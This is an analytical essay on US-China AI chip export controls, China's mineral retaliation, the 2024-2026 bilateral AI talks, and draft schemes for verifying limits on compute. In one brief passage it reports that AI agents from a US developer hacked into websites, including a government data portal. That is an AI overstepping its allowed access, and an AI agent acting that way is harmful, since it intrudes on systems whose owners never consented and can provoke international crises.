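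The rare earth licences of April 2025 had a quicker effect. Carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. At talks in London in June, China promised to license exports to American companies as its part of the truce that allowed H20 sales to resume. John Larkin, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, describes such bargains as transactions that did not change the broader policy. His *Escalate or Stabilize?* also shows how fragile the truce was. In September Washington put 23 Chinese companies on the Entity List, and Beijing opened one investigation into cheap American analog chips and another into American discrimination against its chip industry.

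The measures of 9 October 2025 copied the American system most closely. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A machine worth $10 million would have reached that threshold with $10,000 of the listed materials. This was Beijing's version of the American foreign direct product rule, although it had long condemned long-arm jurisdiction. Washington had gone further on paper in 2024, when it claimed authority over some chipmaking tools that contained any American-origin circuitry.

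In the October measures, the ministry also said it would decide case by case on rare earths for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, storage chips with at least 256 layers, and the tools to produce these chips. It applied the same policy to rare earths for research on AI with potential military uses, and planned to refuse most foreign military buyers. Unusually for a Chinese measure in this dispute, military AI was named as a concern, though the ministry proposed no common limit on it.

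The measures never took full effect. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. Afterwards China suspended the October measures and the second clause of the 2024 notice for about a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Both sides had learned that they could hurt each other, and had suspended measures they had defended as essential to security.

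### Retaliation since November 2026

A week after threatening to respond to the remote-access rule, the commerce ministry extended the truce on minerals. Its Chinese-language notice, published by Xinhua, suspends the second clause until 27 January 2027. The original suspension was due to end on 27 November, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Other parts of the truce, including the pause on the October 2025 rare earth measures, last until 10 January.

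Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, stressed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension lasts only two months and that exporters still need ordinary licences. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reported her remark that the extension doesn't cover the heavy rare earths used in high-performance military magnets, such as dysprosium and terbium.

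Licences can also restrict trade during a truce. American companies waiting for magnets were in much the same position as Chinese companies waiting for H200s. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026) reports that on 6 November Bessent accused China of failing to deliver the rare earths it had promised in Busan. It adds that, according to an unnamed think tank, Chinese rare earth exports to the United States had fallen by 75 per cent in the year since. Without the underlying data, it is hard to know how much of the fall came from refused licences rather than weaker demand or earlier stockpiling.

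Beijing had good reasons to hold back. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials blamed divisions within the administration for the new curbs and saw Trump as their best hope of stopping more. New rare earth controls would have ended the tariff truce. The short extension also let Beijing keep the threat for Xi's next meeting with Trump, due in Miami in December. But the dispute widened on 25 November, when Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Beijing again reserved the right to respond.

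### When China invokes non-proliferation

In its December 2024 notice of the mineral ban, the commerce ministry cited national security and the need to fulfil "non-proliferation and other international obligations". It did not call the ban retaliation. It gave a similar reason for the rare earth licences of April 2025. A year after the first notice, the government criticised countries that restrict technology in the name of non-proliferation in its white paper.

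The materials do have military uses, since manufacturers put gallium in radar chips, germanium in infrared optics and antimony in ammunition. But the ban is hard to describe as non-proliferation, because the United States already has all of these weapons, and nuclear ones too. No treaty required China to deny gallium to American companies, and the ban came the day after a new set of American chip controls, which suggests that it was retaliation.

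Zhou Mi, a Chinese expert, offered a broader defence, telling Global Times that China's controls protect its security and help prevent greater international instability. The second reason closely resembles "Regional Stability", the label BIS gave its chip controls in 2022. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) presents the latest suspension as a sign of goodwill. Neither government has explained how a control improves stability if it is imposed after a dispute and dropped after a summit.

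The first clause of the Chinese notice is a better candidate for imposed arms control. It applies to American military users and military purposes, and Beijing kept it in force when relaxing the rules for civilian buyers. The American chip controls of 2022 did not distinguish between military and civilian buyers. China could make that distinction partly because it risked less by selling to civilians, since gallium is a raw material and does not help American companies catch up with China.

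However, the clause would be hard to enforce because American defence contractors buy components from companies that also serve civilian customers. An ingot sold for phone chargers could end up in a radar. Washington makes the same argument about China's military-civil fusion. Beijing also threatened to punish people from any country who pass Chinese materials to American buyers in breach of the notice, which is a form of the long-arm jurisdiction it condemns.

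### Beijing's limits on buying American chips

Beijing's response to the return of the H20 in July 2025 suggests that access to civilian technology was not its main concern. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in the chip. The regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for advanced chips to carry location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls.

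Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips. According to the *Financial Times*, Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology had offended senior leaders. The newspaper also reported that in September the regulator told large companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, designed for China. Reuters reported in November that the authorities had ordered state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction to remove foreign AI chips. When Washington licensed the H200, Beijing required its own import licences and allowed imports of only part of what American officials had approved.

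Beijing could plausibly have been worried about security, because a chip that reports its location to a foreign company could reveal where a state keeps its computers. It could also plausibly have wanted to protect Huawei, which fits well with its treatment of state data centres. It may also have wanted to show that Washington had offered too little. Chinese companies asked for millions of American chips, so Beijing's restrictions almost certainly hurt them. By accepting that harm, Beijing is putting self-reliance ahead of immediate access to the chips.

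By late 2026 the Chinese government was itself keeping some chips out of the country, which weakens the suggestion that Chinese civilians lack chips only because of American controls. It doesn't refute the peaceful-uses argument, since a country can claim a right to buy something and still decide not to buy it. Beijing also had good reason to doubt the supply, because Washington had already stopped H20 sales once.

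The dispute over tracking could have a longer effect, because a chip that could prove its location might one day let two governments check an agreed limit. It would also help BIS find smuggled goods. Beijing has treated location tracking as a possible back door, at least when an American company supplies it and American officials want it. It might trust a jointly designed system more, but so far it has worried about what Washington could learn.

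Beijing left open whether it would buy American chips in the future. On 23 November 2026, the day Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief with Trump's help, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun about Trump's wish to sell China only less advanced chips, and whether Beijing was in talks to buy them. According to Global Times, Guo replied that China had already made its position on American export controls clear. In that position, China condemns the controls but doesn't specify which chips it would accept or on what terms.

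## AI talks between Washington and Beijing, and the dispute over leverage

Beijing has said little publicly about what it would accept in a negotiation. Direct talks are a better guide, and the two governments have held several on AI since May 2024. China has complained about the chip controls in these talks, while the United States has treated the controls as a separate matter. No public account of any meeting mentions a limit on compute, or an American offer to lift controls in return for Chinese restraint. Analysts disagree about whether the controls make such a bargain more likely, and much of their disagreement is about why each side has been willing to talk.

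### The talks under Biden

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held a single round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that Washington's technology policies were not up for negotiation. Both governments later called the exchange constructive. The White House mentioned American concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions on China's AI industry, a point the White House left out.

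In Geneva, Beijing objected to the export controls, and Washington refused to bargain over them. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office. The controls may have been one reason, but the approaching American election is at least as good an explanation.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise required little change from either side, because it was already American policy and China had shown no sign of wanting to let a computer make that decision. Neither government offered the other a way to verify that it was keeping the promise.

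Xi also complained in Lima about the "small yard, high fences" of American technology controls, but he did not make relief from them a condition of the nuclear statement. Washington did not hold back new controls in return, and released a large package on memory and chipmaking tools sixteen days later. The Lima statement is therefore evidence that the controls do not rule out agreement on AI, at least when the agreement bars neither side from anything it wanted to do.

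### The summits of 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would agree on a protocol of best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the two countries would hold a dialogue, according to the news site Domino Theory, but did not say how it would work.

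Hacking was an immediate worry. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent expected other companies to match the sudden gains of Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic. The Treasury was already working with the eleven largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software. On chips, Bessent said he knew nothing about approvals of H200 sales and that the Commerce Department made those decisions. In effect, he was treating chips as separate from the AI talks, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had come to Beijing for the summit.

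By September the same people were handling AI and trade. Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations on 20 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they also discussed AI. At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi extended the trade truce and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The AI terms the two governments announced do not mention chips, although officials could easily have traded concessions on chips for a safety commitment, since one team covered tariffs, minerals and AI.

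They also did not explain how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also wanted to know who would be at each end of the channel.

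Even so, the channel comes closer to Schelling and Halperin's idea of arms control than any of the chip rules. The American developer OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A quick explanation might prevent an unwanted conflict without reducing anyone's capability, so it would be useful whether or not the chip controls continued.

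Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

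Six days after the speech, BIS released the remote-access rule, which Bessent's department had helped to direct. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent was running the AI talks and helping to tighten the controls in the same month. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, American media reported that Trump had put off tougher limits, and he told reporters that nobody would want to insult China just before arriving. Diplomacy may have affected the timing of some controls, but there is no sign that China gave anything in return for the delay.

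### The outcome in Shenzhen

The official Chinese account of the meeting, from Xinhua, covers AI only briefly. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account doesn't mention chips, military AI or the incident channel.

Bessent's claim that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions went well beyond this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement. Bessent also describes the agreement in two different ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first says that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and later that no major military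 operation should begin without a human. The second version would allow a commander to start an operation and then let software choose every target.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to define which decisions must remain in human hands. Otherwise, he thinks, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment because only one government has described it, and only in an interview.

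Trump's position was unclear. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to 聯合新聞網, he then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work out reasonable rules together. He may have meant that he would accept rules agreed with Beijing but not rules from a world body. That would conflict with the position of China's foreign ministry, which had said in a September statement carried by Xinhua that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance.

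Chips were a minor topic at the talks. Trump left them out of his opening remarks and later said that the leaders had spent little time on Nvidia. Xi said that the two sides should manage differences they couldn't resolve immediately. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV took this as a veiled reference to the new rule. Trump did suggest to Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, and he asked for nothing in return. After the trip, Bessent said that the proper chip restrictions were in place, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

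The talks had produced a dialogue, a planned hotline and two statements about human control. China had protested the export controls throughout but had not refused to take part. Washington had not used the controls to demand restraint or offered to relax them in return for it.

### Whether an American lead helps

Several people argue, for different reasons, that talks with China work best when the United States is well ahead. Bessent said in May that he doubted the two countries "would be having the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us". He could have meant that China talks because it is behind, or that Washington talks because it is ahead and feels safe doing so.

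Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, favours the second explanation. He told AFP, in the Straits Times article, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions. If Chan is right, the lead has mainly made Washington more willing to talk. It could be useful for that reason alone, but it wouldn't show that China will accept limits if the gap grows. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

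Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees the American wish for dialogue as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up, Domino Theory reports. He would hold narrow safety talks while tightening controls to "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". The United States could then write the rules it thinks best and push China to adopt them. In May, Bessent described a similar plan to put American practices and values into the rules and then offer them to the world.

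McGuire's plan may help the United States win the competition, but it may not produce an agreement. Its last step is difficult because China would need a reason to adopt rules written by the country holding it back. Access to chips could be that reason, but only if Washington were willing to sell them, and a policy of keeping the largest possible lead leaves little room for that.

In a policy memo published in May, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety, and both governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argued that a secure lead would give American developers time to be careful. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

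This argument assumes that the leader will use the time for safety. American companies also compete with one another, and chip controls do not reduce that pressure. Trump drew the opposite conclusion when he agreed to the incident channel in September, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His remark suggests that a government can worry as much about losing a lead as about not having one.

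Shared risks are a simpler possible explanation for the talks. Whichever country is ahead, both governments have reason to fear that criminals or terrorists will get hold of powerful models, or that an AI agent will cause a crisis by mistake. China may also value being treated as one of two AI superpowers, and its foreign ministry has presented the dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Because the United States has been ahead in compute throughout the period, there is no way to tell from the record how far its lead, rather than these motives, explains the talks.

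### Whether the controls make safety talks harder

In a published reply to Anthropic's memo, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, said the company had not explained how deeper safety cooperation would survive the diplomatic effects of tighter controls. He also objected that its strategy portrays Chinese progress as the product of loopholes, illicit copying and authoritarian ambition. He argued that such language "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier."

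Beijing's behaviour in November 2026 seems to count against him. It condemned the remote-access rule as economic coercion, but two days later Xi met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety. In July 2024, China had punished Washington for arms sales to Taiwan by suspending talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. It could have suspended the AI dialogue in response to the chip controls, but by late November 2026 it had not.

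But Triolo was writing about technical talks, which are harder than a statement by two presidents. To exchange methods for testing models, as Bessent wants, experts on each side have to discuss what their models can do and how they fail. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can see this too, and if they expect Washington to use what it learns to design better controls, they have good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers.

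The available evidence doesn't yet settle this part of the dispute. Beijing is evidently willing to discuss general principles while the controls are in place. An exchange of test results between Chinese and American laboratories would be much stronger evidence against Triolo's argument, but neither government has announced one.

### Trading controls for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the controls "an act of aggression" in an interview with The Wire China and said that Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a pact on AI safety. He added that the controls had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the United States should not treat them as non-negotiable.

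His two points are in tension. If the controls have achieved little, Washington would lose little by lifting them, but Beijing would have little reason to concede much in return. If they have badly hurt Chinese developers, Beijing might concede a great deal, but Washington would be giving up something valuable. A trade works best when lifting the controls is worth more to China than keeping them is worth to the United States. This is possible, since China also objects to the controls as an insult and an economic burden, but nobody has shown it.

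Trading chips for safety promises is also risky for Washington, because it can't take back a chip once it has shipped it, while China could stop honouring a promise at any time. The two sides could reduce this risk by trading in stages, with each shipment depending on the result of the last inspection, but the agreements so far contain nothing that inspectors could check.

Chatham House doubts that advanced chips are a lasting source of leverage, and thinks both American administrations were wrong to treat them as a permanent chokepoint. Its reasons are that smugglers evade the controls, developers get more out of each chip by improving their algorithms, and countries can gain from AI by spreading smaller models through their economies. It also complains that American policy has been too inconsistent for allies to plan around.

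The article doesn't analyse a bargain with Beijing, although its title calls export controls a poor "bargaining chip". Its argument is awkward for both camps in the American debate. If leverage from chips is shrinking, Washington should use it soon, because waiting to build a larger lead could leave it with less to offer. But if the leverage is shrinking quickly, Beijing can wait. Better algorithms don't remove the need for compute, since a company with efficient software and more chips can still train larger models and serve more users than a rival with efficient software alone.

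Beijing has leverage too. In a Japanese-language CNN analysis of the Shenzhen summit, the Hong Kong law professor Jyh-An Lee suggests that semiconductors may be the most valuable asset in which Washington still has the advantage. Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, points in the same article to China's export controls on critical minerals as a strong means of retaliation. The H20 truce suggested that Beijing can use rare earths to win relief from chip controls, which gives it less reason to limit its own AI in exchange for that relief.

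The strongest scepticism about any agreement comes from a 2026 paper by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank that works mainly on nuclear deterrence. The paper argues that China seeks AI arms control because it is behind, and that China would cheat.

The claim about motive is plausible but less damaging than it sounds. States usually accept arms control because it serves their interests, and a weaker state may want a limit because it would lose a race. Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States in 1922 partly for this reason. The claim also supports the case for leverage, since if it is right, keeping China behind keeps it interested, but that interest will fade if China catches up. Beijing has so far sought dialogue, UN governance and access to technology, and has not proposed a ceiling on its own compute.

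Cheating is a more serious objection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. This is a good reason to refuse an AI agreement that relies on trust, but also a reason to look for one that both sides can check. If China would cheat under any arrangement, McGuire's plan to make it adopt American rules would fail too, and controls would be useful only as a barrier.

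### An invented bargain

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the argument for leverage requires. Each number represents how much an outcome is worth to a government, counting security and money together.

Suppose an unrestricted AI race is worth 40 to China and an agreed cap on compute is worth 30, so China refuses the cap. The United States then imposes chip controls, which reduce the value of racing to 25. If Washington offers the same cap again and promises to lift the controls, China gains 5 by accepting. This is the best argument for using controls as leverage, and it doesn't depend on goodwill.

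The agreement fails if China expects its own factories to replace the missing chips. Suppose domestic chips would raise the value of racing back to 35. Racing would again be better for China than the cap, which is worth 30, so China would refuse and wait.

It also fails if China doubts the promise of relief. The cap is worth 30 to China only if Washington lifts the ban. If Washington keeps the ban, the cap is worth less, say 10, because China would have limited itself for almost nothing. If Beijing thinks the chances are even, it values the cap at 20 and prefers to race, which is worth 25. It would need to be more than 75 per cent sure of relief to accept the cap, since 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25.

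The two doubts make each other worse. If Beijing also sees a 30 per cent chance that Chinese chips will raise the value of racing from 25 to 35, racing is worth 28 on average. Beijing would then have to be more than 90 per cent sure that Washington would keep its word, and few governments are that sure of a rival.

So far the example has left out the American side. Controls make racing more attractive to Washington, because it now races against a weaker opponent. Adding more invented numbers for the United States gives the following table:

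| Outcome | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Race without chip controls | 40 | 35 |
| Race with chip controls | 25 | 52 |
| Equal cap, with the ban lifted | 30 | 50 |

Without controls, the United States wants the cap and China refuses it. Controls make China want the cap, but they also make racing worth 2 more to Washington than the agreement, so the United States refuses.

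The governments could still reach a deal by changing its terms. Suppose a concession takes as much value from one side as it gives the other. Without controls, the United States would have to give China at least 10 and could give up to 15 before a deal left it worse off. With controls, China would have to give the United States at least 2 and could give up to 5, perhaps by accepting a lower ceiling than the American one. In this version, a deal is possible with or without the controls, but the controls change who has to make the concession and leave less room for agreement. If racing under the controls were worth 56 to Washington, no deal would be possible, because China could not make up the difference without ending up worse off.

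Real governments don't assign a single number to each outcome or act as one person. For example, Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, disagreed publicly about how strict the chip rules should be. But any argument that controls will lead to an agreed limit still depends on the same three questions: whether racing has become less attractive to China, whether China believes the controls would be eased in return, and whether Washington would still want the deal.

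### How the example compares with the record

Chinese developers' shortage of compute is strong evidence that the controls have made it harder for China to race. In the example, this is the fall from 40 to 25, but nobody knows how large the real fall has been.

There is no comparable evidence that this has made China willing to accept a cap on compute, because Washington has not publicly offered one. The leverage theory therefore remains untested at the step that matters most for a negotiated limit. Beijing has agreed to talk and to endorse human control, which is a much smaller concession than limiting its data centres. McGuire and Bessent can point to these talks as a beginning, but a government may attend a dialogue for years without intending to accept a limit.

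It is harder to judge whether China expects to replace American chips. Bessent said in the AsiaOne article that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right, Chinese factories won't restore the lost value soon. But China will act on its own forecast, and its limits on H200 imports suggest that it is either more optimistic than Bessent or willing to wait.

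China may also have a reason to wait if Trump lets it buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are older. It would then get some relief without accepting any limit, which would raise the value of racing in the example, just as domestic chips do. Chinese officials might still discount the suggestion of later sales, since Trump will have left office by early 2029 and NDTV reports that Democrats, who will control Congress from January 2027, want stricter controls.

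Doubts about relief have better support in the record, which includes the sudden halt to H20 sales in 2025 and the remote-access rule. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the leaders had agreed. It may have exaggerated, since neither government has published an agreement that forbade the rule, but the complaint shows how little Beijing trusts American assurances about chips. A future administration or Congress could also reverse any relief that Trump promised.

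American reluctance is just as visible. Trump has worried about guardrails, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may be right, but this is also a reason to reject an equal cap, which would shrink the lead. No American official has said publicly how much of its lead Washington would give up for a limit that China could not easily evade.

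Trump described the same obstacle with nuclear weapons on the way home from Shenzhen. 聯合新聞網 reports that he said Xi agreed with the idea of limiting them, but that it is very hard for a country with 4,000 warheads to offer to give up half. The United States is in a similar position with AI chips. It has far more than China, so under an equal ceiling low enough to restrain China, the United States would have to make most of the immediate cuts.

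## Proposals to build agreed compute limits on the controls

Several researchers have drafted limits on compute, some of which build directly on the export controls, but neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed one. One draft would keep the controls but exempt countries that meet certain conditions. Another would hold the United States to the same limit as China. Both would require counting chips, locating them and checking what they are being used for. American officials are learning to do part of this to catch smugglers.

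### An agreement for chip buyers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the October 2022 rules as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for AI chips. The rules gave buyers no way to qualify for the chips, and Belfield, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, wants to add one.

Under his plan, a new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear plants. The countries that supply advanced chips would sign a Secure Chips Agreement and sell large quantities only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards cover it.

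Five suppliers would be enough to start: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country buying chips would join by regulating its AI developers to the agency's standards and keeping a record of its chips. Developers would have to assess the risks before a large training run, protect the finished model from theft and submit it to independent tests. The agency would monitor data centres remotely and might eventually inspect the largest. Belfield suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, so that they could check for tampering with the monitoring without learning trade secrets.

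A country that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to large quantities of the newest AI chips until it complied. It could still buy ordinary processors, and AI chips of this class make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield expects the loss to hurt because each generation is soon outdated, so a stockpile is a poor substitute for a steady supply. He may overestimate how quickly chips go out of date, because when Trump offered China the H200, most of the world's largest publicly known AI clusters still ran on chips of that older generation.

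The scheme would begin with a registry that gives each chip an identity number and records its owners. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough. Auditors would later check the records at random, and manufacturers would add security features to new chips, such as a way to confirm their location. Suppliers would cut off non-members only in the last stage. The earlier stages would help BIS catch smugglers even if no one signed a treaty.

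China could qualify in principle, but Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of hostility between the US and China, Beijing's objections to the controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Beijing would then have to satisfy a body in which it had no vote before it could buy chips. In 2024 Belfield could argue that even this was better than the existing controls, which cut off all access to advanced chips. That argument is weaker now that Washington has licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese companies without asking the Chinese government for any safeguards.

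American developers would also have to meet the agency's standards, so the agreement isn't purely one-sided. But it sets no limit on American compute, and in Belfield's wider plan the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together.

### A ceiling for both countries

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would bind the United States as tightly as China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction whoever builds it, so they do not aim to keep one country ahead.

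The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The 10²⁴ ceiling is very low, at a hundredth of the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A developer who secretly kept 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ceiling.

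Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would give a joint technical body a register of these chips, listing their locations, types and numbers. Each government would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip.

The draft keeps export controls but bases them on membership instead of nationality. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Chipmaking machines would face stricter rules, with every transfer requiring agreement in an executive council made up at first of the United States and China. Read literally, this would let China block the shipment of an ASML machine to Arizona and the United States block one to Shanghai.

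The two proposals differ greatly on reciprocity. Belfield asks China to accept safeguards in return for chips that American companies can already buy. Scher and colleagues ask both countries to accept the same ceiling, which makes their treaty arms control even by Crawford's strict definition. The two countries would still make unequal sacrifices, since Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would be giving up its lead. They also admit that neither government is ready to sign.

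Smaller steps proposed for the meantime include a secure line between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on data centres and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the secure line. The reports and advance notice would go further, because each country would tell the other about its compute.

The draft has a serious gap in its inspections. A member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the executive council had agreed by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Their draft relies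 heavily on the two countries' intelligence services, which might discover a hidden site but could not make the host open it.

### How large a secret data centre could be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI. They think governments could track new chips today, because so few factories make them, and could control the chips in known data centres, if necessary by cutting the power. They are much less confident about finding existing chips that a country has not declared.

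Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It could assign another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch has matched only about 15 per cent of the chips to the buildings that house them, although it looked for only the largest buildings.

Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container. In one small test, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn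 that if a government were hiding a data centre, outsiders couldn't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Whether this matters depends on the ceiling. The proposals they compare would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. If a hidden cluster achieved 40 per cent of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, it would reach those ceilings in the following times:

| Ceiling on one training run | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
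|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

The ceiling Scher and colleagues want is the hardest to police, since a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it within a month. Secretly exceeding a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would be difficult, because a government would have to hide about 100,000 H100s for most of a year. The higher ceiling would still restrain developers eventually. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 200 times that ceiling.

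A ceiling also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ four years later, so the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling to levels that are harder to check. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some AI research, a ban that would be even harder to verify.

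### What export enforcement already develops

To enforce its ban, BIS needs some of the same abilities that a compute limit would require. The table compares those requirements with what is being built for export enforcement.

| Step | Main methods | Readiness | Does export enforcement develop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Registries, shipping records, monitors in factories | Needs engineering but little new research | Partly; it covers exports, not chips sold within the United States |
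| Finding undeclared chips | Satellites, power records, informants | Works for large sites | Partly, through smuggling investigations |
| Confirming where known chips are | Site visits, signals from the chip | Usable now or within about a year | Yes, more than any other step |
| Checking what chips are used for | Activity logs, meters in chips, repeated training | Mostly needs research | Very little |

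*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could use within about a year. Six check where the chips are. Site visits are among the most effective, but they are expensive and a determined smuggler can deceive the inspector. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a building with dummy servers carrying real-looking serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the machines run. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. An owner who had moved the chips to China would struggle to meet the deadline.

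A chip can also help to show where it is. It proves its identity with a secret key, and a server at a known place measures how long it takes to answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A round trip to Guangzhou would take at least 25 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers at most $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a skilled smuggler might use fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is.

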